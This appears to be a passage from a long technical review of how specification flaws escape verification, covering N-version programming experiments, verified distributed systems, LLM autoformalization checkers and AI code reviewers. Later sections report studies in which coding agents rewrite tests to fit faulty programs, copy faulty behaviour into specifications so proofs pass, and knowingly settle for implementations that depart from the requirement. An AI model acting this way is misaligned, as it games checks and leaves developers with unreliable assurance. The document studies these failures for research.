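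After rewording, the model's translations agreed with each other for all 12 requirements. But they could agree and still not match what the writer meant. One requirement said that a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The reworded version says "at exactly the set rate" and doesn't mention volume. If doctors need to prescribe a volume, VERIMED has removed the ambiguity but made the requirement wrong. VERIMED does show the final wording to a user, who could notice the change.

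The method also can't detect an ambiguity if all five translations adopt the same reading. Samples from one model are likely to do this when one reading is much more common in its training data. Unusual systems are most at risk in that case, because their specifications may intend the less common reading.

### Comparing programs written from one specification

Programs can be compared in the same way as translations. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers proposed also using this for testing, by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct if they agree.

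Comparing versions can't reveal a flaw that they all inherit from the specification. If 27 teams correctly implement the lift specification, all 27 programs will switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, and in the building with worn machinery the lift will overshoot the floor under every one of them. Versions disagree only where one of them departs from S or where S allows different behaviour.

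Researchers have mostly asked a narrower question: whether separately written versions at least contain different programming mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of one million. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a "gold" program, which had already been run on several million test cases.

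The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures were independent, the chance that two or more versions would fail on the same test follows from the individual failure rates pᵢ:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀, the chance that no version fails, is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives an expected 127 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed together.

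Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors in separate versions also caused correlated failures, because some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem.

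Supporters of N-version programming, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs, which used a process close to the one their critics favoured, had also found dependent failures. They said their result showed that the technique may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it was useless.

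We can learn almost nothing about specification flaws from the experiment, because the researchers designed it to exclude them. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier study revealed ambiguities in it, and they believed none of the shared faults came from it. The gold program also solved the problem as the specification stated it. If the specification had required a launch against the wrong kind of object, all 28 programs could still have agreed perfectly.

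Other experiments used less polished specifications. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that early studies found the specification to be the major cause of common faults. In one study, three teams wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. The specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 still present after acceptance testing. If those 18 were among the original 104, the project had removed 84 of its 92 other faults and only two of its 12 specification faults. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that ordinary testing removes implementation flaws more efficiently than specification flaws.

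Comparing programs does find some specification faults. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote their versions of a program so carefully that every fault found by running them against each other came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one version and two were in two versions. The teams had filled the gaps differently, so their programs disagreed, much as VERIMED's translations do. If the requirements had clearly stated a wrong number, the programs would all have used it and the comparison would not have exposed the error.

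AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used coding agents to repeat the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to agents from several companies and admitted 48 of the resulting 69 programs to the million-test trial. On 429 inputs, more than one program failed, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs used the circle passing through all three, which is much larger when the points are nearly in line. A few failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

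Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. They chose problems with precise specifications and a single correct behaviour. The new studies give good reason to use different models when comparing programs, but they measure only how well this catches implementation flaws.

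### Bugs around a correct proof

The most a checker can prove about the relation between P and S is that P meets S. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated what can still go wrong after developers have such a proof. They spent more than eight months reading and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data, and found 16 bugs.

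None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although the researchers had specifically looked for bugs there. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but protocols are known to be hard to get right, and the proofs appear to have worked.

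Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and one of these caused IronFleet's build system to accept any program if the prover crashed. The remaining two were in specifications.

A shim-layer bug in Chapar shows how a proof can rest on a false domain assumption. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues had one client store "NA" and then "Request" under the same name. A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. When the network delivered the "NA" update again, the server overwrote "Request" with "NA", and a third client could see the reply but not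 the request. Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as they modeled it. Someone judging the shim layer by that model would call this an implementation flaw, but for the verified program it is a false assumption about the environment.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how well it would find new ones. Part of it duplicates and reorders messages and makes disk operations fail. This works because the people who wrote it knew how real networks and disks behave.

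One of the two specification bugs could be found without such knowledge. An example program for Chapar was supposed to check that a client who could see a post could also see the photo uploaded before it. Instead, it tested for the post a second time, inside a branch that ran only if the post was there, so the check could never fail. A violatability query should catch this.

The other was in IronFleet. A client that receives no reply resends its request, so a server may receive the same request twice and should normally carry it out only once. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reports changes that the verifier accepts. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015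 attempts to find this gap, depending on which function they aimed it at.

This technique uses only S and P, and it works because programmers sometimes implement behavior they wanted but left out of the specification. Its output still needs interpretation, since code that the specification doesn't require may be a deliberate extra. IronFleet's developers agreed that their specification didn't guarantee each request would run only once, but said they had known this and didn't consider it a bug. They left the specification unchanged and added a comment explaining what it doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect that guarantee.

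## Can language models tell whether a formal specification says what was asked?

Autoformalization translates a plain-language statement into a formal language that a machine can check. VERIMED did this with the dialysis machine's requirements, and mathematicians do it when they state a theorem in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks proofs. Language models now write much of this formal text, and any proof that follows is about the formal text, even if that text doesn't match what the original English meant.

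*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because it was valid for the formal statement. A program verifier is likewise right to accept the sorting program that returns an empty list if the specification allows it.

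Automatic checkers can find some mistranslations without reading the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checkers over 13 published collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that they could prove mechanically, such as theorems with counterexamples or with conditions that nothing can satisfy. The count includes duplicates because several collections are versions of one another. But a theorem can be true and provable and still differ from the one requested, which a checker can detect only by comparing the formal text with the English.

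### Translating back into English

The obvious method is to show a language model both texts and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues suspected that knowing the requirement biases this comparison. Once a model knows that someone asked for a sorted list, it is inclined to see sorting in whatever the specification contains. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two models:

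1. The informalizer receives the formal text, with any definitions needed to read it, and describes in plain English what it guarantees. It has no access to the requirement.
2. The judge receives the requirement and this description, but not the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. If they don't, it names the difference.

One test case asks for a program that removes the first element of an array. The formal version is a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which leaves out the last element instead. A hurried reader could miss the error because the expression does drop one element from an end of the array. The informalizer wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", so the judge was comparing two English sentences that plainly disagreed.

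The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each with a requirement, a formal text and a label for whether they match. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts for textbook programs. The others are Putnam mathematics competition problems stated in three proof languages, with 1,296 rows in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. Most of the faults come from deliberate edits to a correct formal text, such as negating a theorem, changing "for all" to "there exists" or shifting a constant.

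A judge could do well on such a benchmark just by noticing that someone had edited the text. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited sound specifications in ways that preserve their meaning, for example by adding a double negation or joining two conditions into one. These controls make up 1,029 of the 1,854 sound rows. Dafny or Lean proved each rewrite in those languages equivalent to the original, and the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites follow rules of logic that hold for any statement. In an earlier version of the experiment, claimcheck's prompts included row names that revealed how each row had been made, so the team removed the names and ran everything again.

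Each score below is the average of the percentage of faulty rows that the judge disputed and the percentage of sound rows that it confirmed. Guessing would score about 50. The informalizer was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The "hints" list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's judge also receives them.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
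|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| claimcheck, judge also reads the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

Compared with the second row, which is the fair baseline, claimcheck gains between 4.2 and 6.0 points. Most of the gain comes from raising fewer false alarms on sound specifications rather than from finding more faults. On Lean, the false alarm rate fell from about 30% to 13%, but the detection rate also fell, from 95.9% to 88.4%, so the single call would have been better there for someone who cared only about missing as few faults as possible. On Dafny, both rates improved.

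The ablations, which removed or changed one part of the tool at a time, support the reason for separating the two steps. When the informalizer could read the requirement, the detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if reading the requirement biased the informalizer's descriptions towards what it expected to find. Removing the English description lowered the rate by 2.8 to 6.0 points compared with the version whose judge also reads the formal text. Leaving some of the benchmark's own rewrites out of the hints changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the hints did not work simply by supplying the answers.

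How much claimcheck helps depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode off, scored 54.7 on Lean alone and 82.2 with claimcheck. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the comparison, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, and when it had the hints, adding claimcheck changed its score by less than a point in every language. Amster and colleagues ran this comparison only with the version whose judge also reads the formal text, so the fully blind version might still help Gemini a little. Even so, one call to Gemini with hints scored higher than claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages.

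Scores this high also suggest the test is too easy. Outright negations make up 92% of the faults in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a translation that asserts the opposite of the requirement is not hard to spot. Each row is also a single contract or theorem, short enough to read in one go.

### How many alarms would be real?

Detection and false alarm rates don't by themselves tell a developer what share of the warnings to believe. That also depends on how many of the specifications are faulty to begin with. As an illustration, suppose a company has 1,000 Dafny specifications, of which 50 are faulty, and claimcheck performs exactly as it did on the benchmark, judging 94.5% of faulty and 91.7% of sound specifications correctly:

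- real faults caught: 0.945 × 50 ≈ 47
- false alarms: 0.083 × 950 ≈ 79

The company would have to read 126 warnings, 37% of them real, and would miss about three faults. With the single call and hints, it would catch 46 faults and get 137 false alarms, so claimcheck mainly saves reading time here.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, and the share of warnings that are real depends heavily on it. Amster and colleagues mention another benchmark whose makers read its specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated. At that combined rate, 267 of the 1,000 specifications would be faulty. Claimcheck would catch about 252 of them and raise 61 false alarms, so about four in five warnings would be real.

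Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give the general formula. If a share e of the translations is wrong, and the judge misses a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

When m and f are both 10%, this share is 79% if 30% of the translations are wrong, but 8% if 1% are wrong.

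They also observed the effect in practice. Their system used GPT-5.2 to translate mathematical statements into Lean and rejected a translation unless both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it highly. Human reviewers agreed that 54 of its 67 rejected translations were wrong. GPT-5.2 alone then graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 of them, only four of which contained real errors.

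Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rather than people, labelled those last 54, so Opus was partly reviewing its own work. In a trial on translations that people had labelled, the two models found 47 of 57 errors. They may therefore have missed one or two here, but that would not change the conclusion. If the models that write specifications improve and the judge doesn't, nearly all of the judge's warnings will be false, and people may well stop reading them carefully.

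### Errors that nobody planted

The mistakes that Zhang and colleagues studied arose naturally, and some are much subtler than a negated theorem. One textbook exercise is to prove that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation follows the English almost word for word, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version without containing the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

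Mechanical feedback can produce more mistakes of this kind. When the translating model could see Lean's error messages, the share of its translations that Lean accepted as well formed rose by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. In those cases, the model had repaired the text until it compiled, but the result no longer stated the theorem.

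Testing a specification on concrete examples checks it without relying on anyone's reading of the formal text. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They converted the specifications into runnable code and tried them on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. A faithful specification must accept every valid input and correct output and reject all others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met this standard on 77.8% of the problems.

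Agarwal and colleagues then asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge specifications that it had written itself. It approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be faulty, a detection rate of 74%, well below claimcheck's 94.5% on Dafny. The two studies used different models and problems, and Codex may have been lenient towards its own work, so we can't attribute the whole gap to natural faults being harder to detect. Codex's errors do not seem to come from misunderstanding the problems. When the team had it write ordinary code for 187 of the problems on which it had written a wrong specification, it solved 153.

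False alarms are also common in tests on natural errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 92 problems, using known errors from sources such as community reports, and asked GPT-5.2 separately about each of six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. With six questions per problem, the correct answer is usually "no", which lowers the second figure. GPT-5.2 did best where the two texts used visibly different definitions and much worse where the logic of the statement had changed in translation.

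Models that write a specification with a faulty program in front of them have a further difficulty, since they sometimes copy the fault into the specification, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*

### Voting, and a second language

Another approach needs no judge. A model translates the requirement many times, a solver groups the logically equivalent translations, and the largest group is chosen. This works if mistakes are scattered, but not if the model repeats one mistake more often than it translates correctly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The task is to return the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, the model Qwen3.6 Flash wrote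 a correct specification five times and one that allows −1 for every list eight times, so the vote selects the faulty version. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (counting positions from zero), but the faulty specification also accepts −1, so it would approve a program that fails to check that position. More attempts probably wouldn't change the result, because this mistake is the model's most likely output.

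Dai and colleagues try to prevent the repetition by making the model express the requirement in two unfamiliar languages. They call such pairs contrapuntal, after the combination of independent melodies in music. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic, some of them probably wrong.
2. A program cuts these into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten specifications, but with the blocks arranged differently.
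3. The model formalizes the requirement ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results, and the method accepts a specification only if it is logically equivalent to one written in the other language.

The formula "if p, then q" might take two blocks in one language ("if p, then …" and "q") and three in the other ("if …, then …", "p" and "q"). Renaming the blocks cannot turn one version into the other, so the model has to work out again how to express the requirement. In the list example, the five correct attempts supplied fragments that rule out −1 when a smaller item exists. Both languages included such fragments, and the specifications that matched across the two languages were correct.

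The team tested the method on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the known right outputs and rejected the wrong outputs of every buggy program they had collected. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was higher than with the best alternative for each model, by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench.

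These are relative gains, and the averages obscure a pattern like the one in claimcheck's results. On LiveCodeBench, the correct share rose from 26% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 58% to 64% for Qwen3.6 Flash with reasoning on, the strongest of the three settings. In that setting, the method did slightly worse on HumanEval+ than translating into English and back (69% against 71%).

The method also abstains often, accepting at least one specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Some of these abstentions are justified, because the initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks. But the two methods' shares of correct specifications are therefore measured on different sets of tasks, and part of the gain may come from answering only the easier ones.

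Dai and colleagues also measured directly whether using a second language makes the errors less alike. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share that were wrong in the same way fell modestly on HumanEval+, from 25.2% to 21.9%, and substantially on LiveCodeBench, from 10.1% to 5.7%. The specifications in both languages are built from the same ten attempts, and most of the wrong ones that got through were for tasks where none of those attempts was correct.

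Disagreement between the languages can reveal a gap in the task description. One task is to check whether a first word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a second, but the description doesn't specify the result when the first word is empty. In ordinary logic, most of the model's attempts that agreed with one another returned "true" for this case. In one of the new languages, eight of ten attempts required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". The description allows either answer, so a tool could ask the person who wrote it which one they intended.

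### Does the specification cause the agreement?

Models can agree because the requirement settles a question, or because they would all have answered it the same way without any requirement. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, separated the two explanations with a control group. Their benchmark concerns the transfer of databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, under a plain-language specification of 18 documents. They define a decision as determined if every program that conforms to the specification must settle it in the same way. If Δ is the set of all decisions and Det(S) the set of determined ones, the determinacy of the specification is:

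det(S) = |Det(S)| / |Δ|

Nobody can examine every program that conforms to a specification, so researchers estimated how much the specification narrows the choices from how often separate language models made the same choice on 75 pieces of database code. Three models agreed on 83.8% of decisions with the full specification and 83.1% without one. Repeated runs of the same experiment on a smaller sample typically varied by about 14 points, so the 0.7-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The models already shared the conventions that the specification set out.

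In a comparison using two models, the specification did raise the share of output that PostgreSQL could load without an error, from 72.0% to 97.3%. But loading is a weak test, and when Grynets and colleagues compared the resulting data with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks matched with or without the specification.

One of the specification's rules was itself a specification flaw, because its example of how to declare a list of text items used a form that PostgreSQL rejects. Models given the specification followed the example and wrote ten invalid declarations, while models without it wrote valid ones. A check of compliance alone would have counted the invalid declarations as successes. The specification was written for the study and describes a fictional company's migration, so the numbers may not apply to real projects. But a control group without the specification is a good idea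 for any method that relies on agreement, including voting among translations.

### When the requirement is wrong

All of these methods for checking translations treat the plain-language requirement as correct. One of the Lean collections contains a problem where it is wrong. For whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, with u = y − 2x, the problem asserts that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The values x = 1 and y = 4 satisfy the equation and give 1 + 2√3, which is not such a power. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the source had swapped two letters, and the correct expression is u + x√3. A faithful translation of the problem as written is therefore false, and claimcheck would be right to confirm that it matches the source.

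GPT-5.2 was worse at finding errors in the source statements themselves than at finding any of the five other kinds of error. Yet mathematics is the easier case, because a calculation can expose the mistake. The text of a lift's requirements, by contrast, doesn't contain enough information to calculate how far the car coasts.

claimcheck's benchmark does include 62 rows in which the requirement is the altered side. In one, the contract still swaps two integers, but the requirement now reads "Assign the second integer to the first integer." A judge can see that the two disagree, but nothing in them shows which one the author meant. The Dafny collection also has 60 rows in which its makers had weakened the requirement and the contract together. Amster and colleagues left these out, because the two texts often still match each other even though both are wrong.

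## Do AI reviewers judge code by the requirement or by the code in front of them?

Andrew Stellman, a software developer and author, thinks most AI code review has a limit he calls the "intent ceiling". A tool that only reads code can work out what the code does but not what its developer meant it to do. In a 2026 O'Reilly article, he illustrates this with an app that the coding agent Claude Code built to tell him when to leave home for his bus. The app predicted the arrival time correctly, but for a bus towards Manhattan when he wanted one going deeper into Brooklyn.

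Stellman's remedy is to write the requirements down first. His Quality Playbook is a set of instructions for an AI tool to derive them from a project's code, documents and discussions before looking for bugs. He ran it on Gson, Google's library for the JSON data format. The tool used users' complaints, some dating back to 2016, to derive rules for handling empty values. It then found that Gson silently accepted a repeated key if the first value was empty, and Gson's maintainers merged the fix. The example is good, although a careful reader might have suspected this bug from the code alone if Gson rejected repeated keys in other cases. Stellman has applied for a patent on parts of the method, so he has an interest in its success.

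Stellman estimates that about half of security defects are above the ceiling, which is more than his sources can support. A 2006 book by Gary McGraw divides security defects roughly equally into implementation bugs and design flaws, and in a series of US government evaluations the best static analysers found 50 to 60% of vulnerabilities. Neither source measured what a language model can find. Stellman also cites a 2024 study of 815 code changes that introduced vulnerabilities, but the five static analysers in that study together missed only 22% of the changes.

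### Reviewers with and without a requirement

If nobody gives the reviewer a requirement, the same code must get the same verdict whichever way the passenger wants to travel, so the intent ceiling follows from the argument about the two lifts. Reviewers often lack a requirement. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists missing descriptions and missing links to the original request among the persistent problems of code review. Some tools do pass this information on. A review prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic reviewers, includes the title and description of each proposed change as evidence of its author's intent.

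A reviewer that has the requirement but still judges by the code would be a more serious problem, because Stellman's remedy would not help. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found early signs of this when it asked a model to decide whether the expected result in a test was correct. The model was less accurate on correct tests when the accompanying code had a bug. In one case it rejected a test because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later study in which tests that models generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

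Reviewers also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models the requirements for more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. The models frequently rejected the correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. Most of the models are now old, but a reviewer that simply trusted the code would not make this mistake, so trusting the code can't be the whole explanation for unreliable reviews.

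### Checks written with a program in view

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four current agents on 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each task gives the agent one specification, usually a sentence or two of documentation, along with the project's code and a program meant to implement the specification. The agent has to write test inputs and a check for whether a program's behaviour is acceptable. Its instructions tell it to treat the specification, not the program, as the standard.

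The researchers then ran each check on the correct program, on a version with a planted violation, and on alternatives that differed only in code the specification does not govern. They called a check faithful if it rejected the violation and accepted the other programs. The violations were hard to find because each had already passed the project's own tests. Claude Opus 5 wrote the violations and GPT-5.6 Sol vetted them. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 tasks and agreed with 98% of the models' decisions.

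The first three columns of figures cover all 291 tasks, for which the agents saw the correct program. The last two compare results on 100 of these tasks when the agents saw the correct program and when they saw the faulty one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Missed violations | False alarms | Faithful | Faithful, correct program shown | Faithful, faulty program shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
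| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.2 | 23.0 | 61.9 | 65 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.7 | 20.6 | 50.2 | 52 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3 | 26.8 | 45.0 | 52 | 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.8 | 15.1 | 62.9 | 68 | 39 |

More test inputs would have helped only partly. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the violation, the agents' checks were still too weak to detect about three quarters of the violations that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek had missed, about half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, and about a third of those GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

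A task from the astronomy library astropy shows how an agent can end up rewriting a check to match faulty code. One function validates a setting that selects a cosmology, a model of the universe. Its documentation requires a TypeError if the value is anything other than None, a string or a Cosmology object, but the faulty version also accepts numbers. Suppose an agent sees the faulty version and writes a check that the number 1 raises an error. The function returns 1 and the check fails, so the agent has to decide whether the program or the check is wrong. If it blames the check, it will rewrite it to allow numbers, and the faulty version will pass. If it also makes the check require that numbers come back unchanged, the correct version will fail.

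When a program failed one of their checks, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always attributed the failure to the check. Their detection rates fell from 66% to 33% and from 75% to 44%, respectively, when they were shown a faulty program. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek usually attributed the failure to the program, and their detection rates hardly changed. Their faithfulness fell because their checks rejected the correct program, which the models had not seen, on 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively, up from 4% and 15%.

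Zhong and colleagues treat the loss of 19 to 31 points as evidence that all four agents base their checks on the program they see. This is convincing for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. For the other two, a simpler explanation is that a correct program helps an agent debug its checks. If the agent runs an overly strict check on a correct program, the check fails and the agent can relax it. With only a faulty program to run, the agent can't tell whether a check failed because it was too strict or because the program violates the requirement.

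GPT-5.6 Sol was shown the correct program when it wrote its check for the astropy task, and the check avoids both errors. The check uses only the input to determine whether the specification requires a TypeError. It accepts any outcome for other inputs, such as a string that names no known cosmology, because the specification sentence doesn't cover them.

Hiding the program keeps a model from copying it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote test oracles for ten real bugs from the requirement alone, and the oracles agreed more with the requirement than with the program. This is expected, since the models had no program to read, and ten bugs is a small sample. Hiding the program is the same kind of remedy as claimcheck's, which hides the requirement from the model that describes a formal specification.

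### Formal specifications written from faulty code

Models also copy faults from a program into the formal specifications they write for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving three models 903 incorrect C programs, which people had written for programming contests, along with the problem descriptions. The models didn't know that the programs were incorrect.

A faithful specification should make verification fail for every one of these programs. Of the 2,709 specifications, 979 were not valid formal text. The researchers sorted the other 1,730 by running them on the contests' test cases:

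- **Correct** (676, or 39%): the specification matches the requirement, and the program fails verification.
- **Wrong** (368, or 21%): the program fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement either.
- **Misled** (111, or 6%): the program passes because the specification follows its faulty behaviour.
- **Weak** (74, or 4%): the program passes because the specification is too loose to exclude the fault, as in the example of the empty list.
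- **Other** (501, or 29%): the tests could not settle the matter.

Misled specifications are fairly rare, but they outnumber weak ones by three to two, and each allows a valid proof of a faulty program. The sorting is approximate, as it agreed only moderately with people's judgements on a sample of 150 specifications (kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, depending on the model).

The verifier rejected the faulty program in 89% of the valid cases. But when the same models wrote specifications for 500 correct programs, the verifier also rejected the program in 69% of the valid cases, often because it couldn't complete a proof. A rejection would therefore give a developer little evidence that the program was faulty.

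Models also have an incentive to copy the code when they write a specification, because a copied specification is easier to prove. In one contest problem, the first diamond is a single cell, each later one adds every neighbouring cell, and the program has to return the number of cells in the nth. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it wrote a specification requiring exactly that formula, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the number step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the definition and the formula agree. The copied specification is useless as a check, because a program with a wrong formula would pass just as easily against a copy of that formula.

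Across the three models, specifications for correct programs passed verification 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code and 18.5% when they were also given the requirement. A tool that keeps revising a specification until the proof succeeds will therefore tend to bring it closer to what the program does. To prevent this, Wang, Chen and colleagues had the model first work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, and let a judge later end the revisions even if verification was still failing. With this procedure, the share of correct specifications for faulty programs rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse.

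### Evidence that models do use the requirement

Another result in the same study points the other way. In HoarePrompt, a model describes in plain English what is true at each point of a program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement, without using a formal specification. With this method, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the faulty ones in a set of 557 contest programs. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini was much less reliable, approving 60.5% of the correct programs and 20.2% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.5 can evidently compare a program with a clear requirement, so its poor formal specifications may be due more to the difficulty of writing them than to neglect of the requirement.

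Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, found something similar in the written reasoning of coding agents. They ran four openly available models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic changes to existing software. One model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the agents' reasoning, and an agent compared each claim with the task description, the code and the documentation. It marked 5.5% of the claims about the task's requirements as faulty, compared with 13.5% of the claims about existing code. The researchers reviewed a sample of the claims marked faulty and confirmed 86% of them.

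If the agents had been ignoring the requirements, they would probably have described them less accurately than the code. But the requirements may also be easier to describe accurately, because SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail and an agent can often make a true claim by restating the task. A claim about the code may depend on files that the agent has only partly read.

Mistakes about requirements also do disproportionate harm. The researchers traced defects in 127 of 188 failed attempts to 182 faulty claims, and 61 of these, or a third, concerned the requirements. By a rough calculation from their counts, a faulty claim about a requirement was about three times as likely to lead to a defect as one about existing code.

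In one task, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users of the forum software NodeBB. It wrote: "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals. The agent could have corrected its reading of the requirement by looking more carefully at the code. A reviewer who judges by the requirement therefore still has to read the code, because a short requirement often depends on facts about the software it applies to.

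### Agents that accept a departure

An agent can also understand a requirement, think of a way to meet it, and then do something else. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option. The agent that wrote refine, the function that could overwrite properly converted fields, first considered a version that would have left those fields alone. It dropped that version to keep some of the original error messages, which nobody had asked it to do.

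The definition builds on Zave and Jackson's formula. The rejected option meets the requirement given the task description, while the chosen one meets it only if the agent adds a premise of its own. Wang and Zhang sorted these premises into four types, shown here with the number of reports from two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 113 long programming tasks:

- The requirement can be read another way (113 reports).
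- Some of the situations it covers will not arise (117).
- A weaker version is good enough (51).
- It conflicts with another requirement, so one of them can give way (36).

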